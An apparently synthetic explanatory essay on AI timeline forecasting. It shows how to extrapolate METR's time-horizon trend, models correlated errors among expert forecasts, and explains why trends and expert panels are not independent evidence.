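# Combining trend extrapolation with correlated expert forecasts of AI timelines

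## Why a trend and a panel of experts are not independent evidence

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters make these estimates mainly by extending a curve fitted to past measurements or by asking experts for a date. When the two methods give nearly the same date, readers will be more confident in it, but how much more confident they should be depends on whether each method could have been wrong without the other.

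The time horizon is a widely used measure of the length of task an AI system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024.

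*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. This length, the 80% horizon, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. If the 80% horizon also doubles every seven months, it grows from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 hours at the end of December. The trend and the experts therefore give the same date, around the turn of the year, for AI completing 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time.

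That looks like strong confirmation. But on May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that the curve and the experts had spread over eight months was there within three weeks. If the year ends well above 3.5 hours, which seems likely, they will all have been too slow together. (The match also depends on which trend one fits. A doubling time of four months gives about 6.4 hours for the end of December.)

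### The terms

A *milestone* is a defined AI capability whose arrival date someone wants to forecast. A *trend fit* is a curve through past measurements, extended forward, and the *crossing date* is when the curve reaches the level that defines the milestone. A *judgemental forecast* is a person's forecast, stated with its uncertainty, for example as the dates by which she gives the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), a review of the methods, notes that statistical models typically beat human intuition where data is plentiful and structured, and that people can do better where it is sparse. AI timelines fall between these cases because the measured series covers only a few years and the target usually lies far beyond it.

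*Forecast error* is the forecast date minus the date on which the milestone in fact arrives. If a panel names January 2030 and the milestone comes in January 2029, the error is +12 months. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean, and its square root, the standard deviation (σ), turns that back into months. *Error correlation* describes how strongly two sources tend to miss in the same direction:

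$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e_1, e_2)}{\sigma_1\,\sigma_2}$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two errors, and the covariance in the numerator is the average product of their distances from their means. A ρ of 0 means the errors are uncorrelated, and a ρ of 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion; ρ can also be negative. Since the milestone arrives only once, it helps to think of ρ as the analyst's judgment about how the errors are related. If learning that the crossing date was two years too late would make her expect the experts to be late as well, her ρ is above zero.

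*Bayesian updating* is the rule for how much to change one's mind in response to evidence. A forecaster starts with a probability for each candidate date, asks how likely the new evidence would be if the milestone came on that date, and shifts probability towards the dates that make the evidence more likely. For a second piece of evidence, the forecaster asks how likely it would be for each date *given the first piece*. An expert who simply reads her date off METR's chart will report that date regardless of when the milestone will actually come, so a forecaster who has already used the chart should not update at all on hearing her.

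### Experts share evidence and read one another

Financial consultants who work from the same dataset will give related advice, and *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) uses them to illustrate what it calls a common origin. Its formal version is short:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid \theta) = \sum_x Q(x \mid \theta)\prod_j \gamma_j(y_j \mid x)$$

The dataset x depends on the truth θ (here, the real date) through Q, and each adviser j forms a report $y_j$ from x in her own way, through $\gamma_j$. The reports are independent given x but correlated given only θ, because a misleading dataset misleads every adviser at once.

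Experts also become less independent when they read one another's forecasts. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who each see the forecasts of their neighbours in a network and revise their own before reporting to a decision-maker. Each report therefore already combines several forecasts. If Ann and Ben have both read Carla's forecast and used it to revise their own, it enters the average of the three reports three times.

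Some AI forecasts already draw on other experts' opinions, and for good reasons. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts the forecasts of some AI company researchers as modest evidence that automated AI research will arrive soon. It argues, sensibly, that if nobody at the companies expected full automation of coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. But an analyst who then polls both the AI Futures forecasters and those researchers counts the researchers' opinions twice.

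*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that many replicated experts (ρ = 1) are no more accurate than one, whereas many independent experts together come close to perfect information. Real panels fall somewhere between these two extremes.

### Experts have seen the trend

An analyst who fits a curve to METR's data and then adds the following three forecasts as independent evidence counts that data four times. The AI Futures forecasters call METR's horizon "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation", and they cited a revised doubling time among their reasons for moving their dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* lists METR doubling times of roughly 3.5 months in 2025 among the reasons for its author's update. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog whose author now works at METR,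 also checks her predictions against the time horizon.

The experts may still add something to the trend. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasters explain that their overall views rest partly on their modelling and partly on intuition. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, share a model and its data but still differ. Lifland guesses that their biggest difference outside the model's explicit parameters is "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far progress in coding agents will carry. METR's chart doesn't include such intuitions, which may be worth a lot or a little.

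Some experimental evidence supports taking such differences seriously. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) treat each forecast as the best estimate from the part of the available information that the forecaster uses. Older models treat the differences between forecasters as noise, like the variation between repeated readings from one instrument. The team compared the two approaches on probability forecasts of world events and on 416 undergraduates' guesses about the weights of 20 people in photographs, and the information-based model did better on both. The students all saw the same photographs but brought different information to the task because they used different parts of what they saw. Experts who all look at METR's chart can also draw different information from it.

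An expert's forecast reflects partly the trend and partly her *private information*, meaning what she knows that is not already in the trend or in the other forecasts. Only the private information adds new evidence, so a joint model has to separate it from the rest.

### One event can make every source wrong

If the training of large models halted, the experts' dates and the crossing date of any curve would all be too early, even if the experts had never met, read each other's work or seen METR's chart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as ways progress could stall. Its analysis largely assumes that none of these happens.

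A careful expert may have allowed for a halt by moving her 90% date later. That reflects her uncertainty honestly, but it doesn't reduce the correlation, because her median will still miss on the same side as everyone else's if the halt comes. Private information about the present can't remove this correlation, because the halt would happen in the future.

Surprises in the other direction work the same way, and one came in the winter of 2025–26. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a survey from late 2025, reports that benchmark performance outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. The Redwood post describes one model after another exceeding its author's expectations. By February, Planned Obsolescence found its own January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, and the AI Futures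 forecasters wrote that agentic coding had moved faster than they expected. All four sources report faster progress than forecast, within the same few months. Independent errors would not usually all fall in the same direction like this, but the pattern doesn't measure ρ, because a consistent bias toward late dates would also produce it. An analyst who knows the size of that bias can subtract it.

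### Agreement and error correlation are different things

When forecasts come in, an analyst can see how closely they agree, but she can't measure how correlated their errors are because nobody knows the errors yet. The following example shows why she can't infer that correlation from the agreement.

If two forecasters have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 5 months, the gap between their dates has a standard deviation of about 7 months, and their average is typically off by about 3.5 months. Now suppose they also share an error with a standard deviation of 12 months. The shared error moves both dates by the same amount, so the gap does not change, but their average is now typically off by about 12.5 months. The correlation between their errors, ρ, rises from 0 to 0.85. An analyst who sees two dates a few months apart therefore cannot tell from the spread whether the forecasters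 share an error.

Forecasters can also disagree and still have strongly correlated errors. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" (an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians were about two years apart, but both moved earlier by similar amounts, largely because of the same data. If METR's tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are, both medians will be too early.

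Forecasters may also agree because they are right, and the evidence they share can be excellent. METR's measurements are no less reliable because many people have read them, and excluding every expert who has seen them would exclude most of the experts worth asking. A combined forecast can include these experts as long as it counts the shared evidence only once.

Suppose a reader starts at 50% for a milestone before 2030, and three experts who also started at 50% each tell her 70%. If each expert relied on separate evidence, she should go to about 93%, because she now has all three pieces of evidence. She should stop at 70% if they all relied on the same chart. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) analyzes the general case for yes-or-no events and finds that shared information tends to reduce how far the reader should move from her starting point. It also reports that shared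 information is common in practice, because experts often have similar models or training.

### RAND's claim about independent methods

The RAND review takes the opposite view. It describes expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-centric models (which project from computing power and investment) as independent ways to forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive. All three have moved towards earlier dates, and the review says "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal".

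Several prominent forecasts have moved earlier by more than a decade since 2020. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task went from 2060 in a 2022 survey of AI researchers to 2047 in the 2023 survey. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A well-known compute model from 2020 had a median around 2050, and reruns with newer trend data give central estimates around 2030.

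"Independent" can fairly be taken to mean that the methods work differently. Badly worded questions can skew a survey, thin trading can skew a market, and a bad guess about the human brain can skew a compute model. These flaws have little to do with each other, so a shift that shows up in all three is unlikely to come from any single flaw. The claim is modest because it concerns the direction of movement, not specific dates, which Sarma and colleagues rate as a weak signal.

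The agreement would count in full, however, only if each method's error were unrelated to the others' once the true date is fixed. Much Bayesian theory assumes this about experts because it keeps the mathematics manageable. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) warns that the assumption may be too demanding, and instead lets each expert see some subset of a common list of signals. RAND's three methods seem to share signals in this way. Market forecasts often jump after major model releases, which AI researchers also follow, and the compute models moved when their makers put in faster growth in compute and efficiency. The review itself later attributes the shift to "observable trends in compute, investment, and capability". This is probably correct and a good reason to believe in the shift, but it also describes a common cause. If people have misjudged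 what the visible progress means for AGI, all three methods can carry the same mistake.

Each method strengthens the signal somewhat, as long as it brings some information of its own. Calling the methods "independent" ignores the open question of how much stronger the signal gets. Elsewhere the review is more careful, warning that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". It advises decision-makers against averaging forecasts as if each were an independent data point.

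### What the analyst has to decide

There is no accepted theory of how to combine expert opinions, and McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the field's major challenges. Whoever combines the forecasts has to make the following choices, roughly in this order, and should write them down.

1. What exactly is the milestone? The trend and the experts must be dating the same thing. In the 2023 survey, asking about "full automation of labor" instead of machines that outperform humans at every task moved the median by 69 years.
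2. Which measurements and which curve give the crossing date, and how much *structural uncertainty* should surround it? That is the doubt about whether the trend has the right form and will continue, on top of the statistical error of the fit.
3. Whose forecasts go in, and how do answers to different questions become forecasts of this one milestone?
4. How strongly do the experts' errors move together? The answer fixes the effective number of experts, which is usually well below the number of people on the panel.
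5. How much of each expert's forecast repeats the trend? That part must not count a second time.
6. Where do common events such as a halt in training enter? They belong to every source at once, and an analyst who gives each source its own separate chance of a halt will let the halts average out.
7. Which past forecasts can test the result? A *backtest* makes the forecast again with only the data available at some earlier date and compares it with what followed.

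## Turning a capability trend into a range of dates

Each dot on METR's chart shows an AI model's release date and its time horizon. METR estimates the horizon by running a regression on the model's successes and failures. To date a milestone, an analyst uses a second regression to fit a line through the horizons, then extends the line to the level that defines the milestone. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the work is deciding how wide the range around that date should be.

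### From success rates to a time horizon

Most published doubling times are based on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 software tasks. METR recruited engineers and timed their attempts, typically about four per task, then used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, it used an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt each task several times, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure.

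Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out METR's regression. For model j and a task that takes a person time t, the probability of success p follows

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t$$

The left side is the log odds of success. The parameter $\alpha_j$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta_j$ is how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the log odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. At 80% they are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is $1.39/\beta_j$ doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

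The last model in the series, Anthropic's Mythos preview, has horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. These are 2.5 doublings apart, so β is about 0.56. Doubling the length of a task from 17.4 to 35 hours lowers the model's chance of success from 50% to about 36%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that both horizons are predictions from a fitted curve.

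### From horizons to a crossing date

The analyst then regresses the log horizon of frontier models on their release date d:

$$\log_2 H = a + b\,d$$

On this scale a straight line means that the horizon doubles in a constant time, D = 1/b. METR's first regression makes no use of release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth is a finding and not something the method builds in. If H* is the horizon that defines the milestone, the crossing date is

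$$d^* = \frac{\log_2 H^* - a}{b} = d_0 + D\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

where $(d_0, H_0)$ is any point on the line.

Take a work-year of 2,000 hours as the milestone, and start from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167, which is 7.38 doublings. When METR (2026) introduced the 1.1 suite in January, the doubling time depended heavily on where the fit began:

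| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Days for 7.38 doublings | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 657 | November 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 967 | September 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 1,447 | January 2030 |

These doubling times predate a March 2026 correction in which METR lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The lower values flatten the trend line, so the corrected doubling times for the same models would be somewhat longer.

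*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will start building their own software, gives a newer estimate. Using METR's data file as of October 2026, it finds a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. That is almost the same as METR's January figure, presumably because strong new models offset the correction.

Malo and colleagues' line reaches a 40-hour work-week around December 2026 and a 167-hour work-month around September 2027. At the same pace it reaches a work-year around December 2028, three months later than the calculation that starts from Opus 4.6. The difference arises because Opus 4.6 sits above the line, which only gets to 12 hours around May 2026. An analyst who starts from the latest record-holder treats any luck in that model's score as permanent progress, so the fitted line is the better starting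 point. (The examples below keep the February start for simplicity.)

METR has since extended the suite in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

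### The variance of the crossing date

If the errors in the fit are small, a first-order approximation gives the variance of the crossing date:

$$\operatorname{Var}(d^*) \approx D^2\left[\operatorname{Var}(a) + d^{*2}\operatorname{Var}(b) + 2d^*\operatorname{Cov}(a,b) + \operatorname{Var}(\log_2 H^*)\right]$$

The last term accounts for uncertainty about the threshold and assumes it is unrelated to errors in the fit. If the analyst measures dates from the average release date in her data, the covariance is zero in an ordinary regression. The slope's contribution to the uncertainty then grows with distance from that average date, so a fit that looks tight over the data can still leave the estimate for 2030 very uncertain.

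A rougher version uses only published numbers. With n doublings to go from a starting horizon $H_0$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(d^*) \approx n^2\operatorname{Var}(D) + D^2\operatorname{Var}(\log_2 H_0)$$

Malo and colleagues' interval for the doubling time implies a standard deviation of about 13 days, which grows to 98 days over 7.38 doublings. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.95 doublings, or 122 days. The combined standard deviation is 157 days. With a central date of September 2028, the 90% range runs from about the start of 2028 to the end of May 2029.

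This approximation treats the two errors as independent, although the slope also depends on Opus 4.6. It also misses the skew that comes from dividing by b. Resampling avoids the second problem. Malo and colleagues resampled their models with replacement 10,000 times and refitted the line each time to get a new crossing date. For the work-month, 90% of these dates fell between April 2027 and February 2028. They note that their procedure leaves out uncertainty about METR's sample of tasks.

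Either way, the range is too narrow. Two of the three dates in the table, November 2027 and January 2030, fall outside the 17-month range for the work-year, and they differ only because their fits begin in different years.

### Which part of the past to fit

Fitting the trend to a short window of data picks up a change of pace sooner but relies on fewer models, while a long window averages over periods in which companies built AI in different ways. No statistical rule can determine the right window, because that depends on whether the next few years will be like the last two or the last seven.

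Recent evidence points towards a faster pace. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes a METR investigation inside Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

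Zvi also describes a disagreement that greatly affects the dates. Someone who looks only at public models can see a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. The slope looks steeper when Anthropic's internal models are included. A one-time jump worth one doubling brings the crossing date forward by 131 days, while a doubled pace would cut the remaining 967 days to about 480.

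The investigation measured progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found that a model's score predicts its log time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). Growth in their index implies that the time horizon doubles every four to five months. This second estimate of the trend is useful because it draws on 38 benchmarks, but it relies on METR's horizons to convert scores into task length. Their own extrapolation to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, a range of more than a factor of ten.

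### Errors in the horizons

Repeated runs of a model on the same task add less information than independent runs would, because a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

METR treats its figures for how long humans take to complete tasks as exact, but they contain errors too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with almost entirely AI-written code, included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the trend. The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

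A constant error moves all the points up or down together, which shifts the crossing date but does not change the slope. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about five months at 131 days per doubling. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which makes the date seven to ten weeks earlier.

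Errors that grow with task length are worse because they change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary engineer would need. The strongest models' measured horizons would then be too short, and the measured doubling time too long. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that cannot be tested with the public data.

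### What a measurement ceiling does to recent points

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and others that it mostly fails. The longest tasks in the 228-task suite take people about 30 hours, and the best models of 2026 solved some of the hardest, so there were too few failures to estimate the upper end precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points to the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Using the lower end of that interval would make the crossing date about five months later, and using the upper end would make it about ten months earlier.

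METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and Malo and colleagues follow its rule of leaving such models out of the fit. The rule is understandable, but dropping models because they scored too high removes the points that would steepen the line, so the estimated doubling time is too long. Including Mythos at exactly 17.4 hours is also risky, because the true value could be much higher or lower and a point at the end of a line strongly affects its slope.

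A better option is to treat the model as a *censored* observation, one known only to lie above a limit. With H in hours, 16 hours is 4 on the log scale. If models scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, a censored model from date d contributes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a + b\,d - 4}{\sigma}\right)$$

to the likelihood, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The regression then uses the fact that the model passed 16 hours and makes no claim about how far. (If the analyst doubts even that, she can lower the limit.)

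### Changing the suite changes the scale

Adding harder tasks lets a test suite measure longer horizons, but it can also widen the measured gaps between systems. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) took seven AI systems that METR had measured on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, and regressed the new log horizon on the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390.

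At face value, one doubling on the old task suite equals 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 7 months on the old suite would therefore be 5.8 months on the new one for the same AI systems. Some of the apparent speed-up between METR's first paper and its 2026 figures may come from the change in tasks.

The evidence for this is thin. Costa calculates that with seven systems, the comparison could reliably detect only a departure of about 25% from a slope of 1, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. METR reports that most of its 14 re-estimated horizons lie within the old confidence intervals. But it did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a fit that goes back to 2019 must use their estimates from the old suite. Few other measurements could resolve the question, since METR's programme supplies nearly three-quarters of the quantitative results in Costa's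 audit.

The extended suite of November 2026 raises the same problem. To join its horizons to the older ones, an analyst needs many models with scores on both suites, preferably weak models as well as strong ones.

### Whether the line stays straight

In METR's logistic regression, each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted one flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for all the AI models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version did on all 12 of their measures, and most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to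 15 minutes.

The old and new estimates are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era. A trend line fitted to data from 2023 onward starts with those models, so the correction can still change its slope.

The larger problem is that the 228 tasks only cover lengths up to 30 hours, which includes just 1.3 of the 7.38 doublings between 12 hours and a work-year. The suite has no tasks in the range of the other six doublings, so it provides no evidence of how difficulty grows with human time there. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the relationship to stay straight in that range. The horizon could rise sharply with little real progress if the relationship flattens again, or stall while AI keeps improving if it steepens.

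In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) question whether growth is exponential. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to data on 15 frontier models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025, whereas METR's original study had found one far in the future. They suggest that basic language models were already levelling off when companies began training them to reason step by step, and that the new technique kept overall capability rising. On this view, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

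The sigmoid has a far smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but this comparison means little. Ge and colleagues measured error in raw time, so the few longest horizons dominate the result, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits optimize different things.

Results from later models are a more serious objection. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, from August 2025, has a horizon of about 3 hours, so a sigmoid that passes near it with an inflection in June should level off at around 6 hours or less. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the preprint appeared, and Mythos went higher. Measurements at the top of the suite are noisy, so there is a little doubt that Opus 4.6 exceeded the sigmoid's limit, but much less doubt that at least one of the two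 models did.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version with separate sigmoids for basic ability and reasoning, which puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. The measured series ends before then, so it cannot refute this version. They never meant either curve as a rigorous forecast, but they are right that data from the exponential part of a curve are of little help in predicting when it will bend.

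### How an earlier trend performed

Malo and colleagues fitted the trend only to frontier models from 2023 and 2024, then compared its predictions with the eight measured frontier models that came later. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, and the median ratio of observed to predicted was 3.6. That is 1.85 doublings, or eight months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

The eight results aren't independent, because a line that is too shallow will fall below every later model. The 1 in 256 chance of all eight landing above a well-placed line assumes independence, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. The test is closer to a single observation that the pace picked up after 2024. That is evidence against the view that the trend had already bent downwards by 2025, but it does not show that today's steeper trend will continue, because the pace could change again in either direction.

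### The threshold and the gap to real work

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the fit. If the milestone is a project that would take three people a year, the threshold is 6,000 hours. Tripling the threshold adds 1.58 doublings, or about 207 days if each doubling takes 131 days.

Requiring 80% success makes the dates later. On Malo and colleagues' faster fit, the work-month date moves from September 2027 to September 2028, and the work-year date is January 2030. On the fit from 2019, the 80% work-year date is August 2032.

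Most milestones that people care about involve real work, which differs from METR's tasks in known ways. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list: a program can score every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. His conclusion that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers goes too far, but METR's November update shows a gap between its tasks and real work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

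OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data for roughly estimating the gap. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success on research tasks inside the company rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's logistic curve to them, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, had a horizon of about 6 hours on METR's suite. The gap in the spring was therefore at least a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings, which is about a year at 131 days per doubling.

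An increase in time horizon from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months implies a doubling time of about five months, which is within the range of METR's figures.

Naam is much more sceptical of the same kind of data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that extrapolations of METR's chart overstate what AI can do in real research by a large and growing margin. He relies on 80% success, where the OpenAI numbers do look worse. The same two curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Those horizons are far shorter than the tasks in the data, so the estimate is fragile. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work. Still, an analyst whose milestone requires reliable work should take Naam's objection seriously.

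The forecast can account for the gap by raising the threshold. If real tasks lag the benchmark by g doublings, the benchmark horizon has to reach $2^g H^*$ before the milestone arrives. With g = 2.8, a real work-year corresponds to about 14,000 benchmark hours. The analyst should give g its own uncertainty, which is large in this case.

### Adding structural uncertainty

For a milestone on the benchmark itself, g is zero, but the range from the start of 2028 to May 2029 still assumes that the fitted pace continues. There are two simple ways to relax that assumption.

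One option is to average over fits. The analyst gives each window a weight and adds the variance between the windows' crossing dates to the variance within each fit. With equal weights on the three dates in the table, the standard deviation between them is 325 days. Combining this with the statistical standard deviation of 157 days gives a total of 361 days. The weights reflect a judgment about which past period the future will resemble, and three windows that share most of their data should not be treated as three independent estimates.

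The other is to let the future pace differ from the fitted one by an unknown factor:

$$d^* = d_0 + n\,D\,e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, s^2)$$

A positive ε means slower progress. The error scales with the distance to the milestone, so the range of dates is wider for a work-year milestone than for a work-week one.

To choose s, the analyst can look at how much the pace has varied. Doubling times of 89 and 196 days differ by a factor of 2.2, and if they mark one standard deviation either side of the middle, s is about 0.4. The statistical error of 157 days, about 16% of the 952 days that 7.38 doublings take at 129 days each, raises the total to 0.43. The central date stays at September 2028, but the 90% range now runs from May 2027 to May 2031. It was 17 months wide and is now four years wide. (Averaging over fits gives a similar spread, which is no confirmation, because both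 methods draw on the same doubling times.)

With s = 0.4, a doubling of the pace has a probability of only about 4%, yet METR's investigation suggests that it may already have happened at Anthropic. Raising s to 0.6 would make a doubling more likely, but it would also imply a 5% chance of a work-year horizon by January 2027, which is hard to believe. An analyst who accepts METR's finding should instead shorten D and use s only for changes she has no evidence about yet.

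Neither method allows for the trend stopping, so the analyst needs a separate probability that the horizon never reaches the threshold. If she sets it at 10%, the median moves only two months later, to November 2028, but there is no longer a date by which the forecast gives a 90% chance of reaching the threshold. She should keep this probability separate from the rest of the trend's error, because whatever stops the trend would probably make the experts' dates wrong too.

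## Making expert forecasts comparable

A trend fit gives a date for one exact threshold, with a variance. Expert surveys may ask about different milestones, and experts answer with years, probabilities or "never". To combine the two, an analyst has to convert each expert's answer into a date for her own milestone and estimate how far off that date is likely to be.

### Current forecasts of AGI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 among 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large-scale expert survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about AGI in April and May 2026. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the forecast on the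 platform Metaculus as of February 2026.

| Forecasters | Asked in | Milestone | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence: machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
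| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | First general AI system, by a four-part test | 2033 |

The Metaculus median had moved two years later over the preceding year, although the longer-term trend was towards earlier dates. It has hardly changed since. On July 26, 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032.

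The institute's definition covers only non-physical work. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as a human, and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus test too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other AI, but also too lenient because a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

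### Matching the milestone

Some panels have answered questions on the trend's own scale. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Malo and colleagues' trend for 80% success, traced back from the date it gives for work-month tasks, reaches eight hours in early 2027. The trend and the median expert differ by about three years on the same milestone, so a difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap.

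If the panel did not date a milestone, the analyst needs an estimate of L, the time from that milestone to the one the panel did date. She subtracts L from the experts' date and adds the variance of L to the variance of that date, assuming L and the date are unrelated. Evidence about L is hard to find. Machines that did every task more cheaply than people would pass nearly all of the institute's test, so AGI in the institute's sense should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the institute's experts gave a later median date for AGI than AI researchers had given for high-level machine intelligence two and a half years before. Some of the difference may come from a delay between a system's arrival and the panel's agreement that it has arrived. The rest presumably comes from who answered and how the questions were asked.

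Comparing forecasts also requires knowing exactly what the respondents were forecasting. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe a question about how many panelists would choose a given scenario. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenario itself, then revised the text after readers objected. A panelist can be sure that 30% of her colleagues will pick a scenario she considers very unlikely.

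### How far wording moves the answers

The definitions of high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour don't easily explain the 69-year gap between their forecast dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they don't know the cause.

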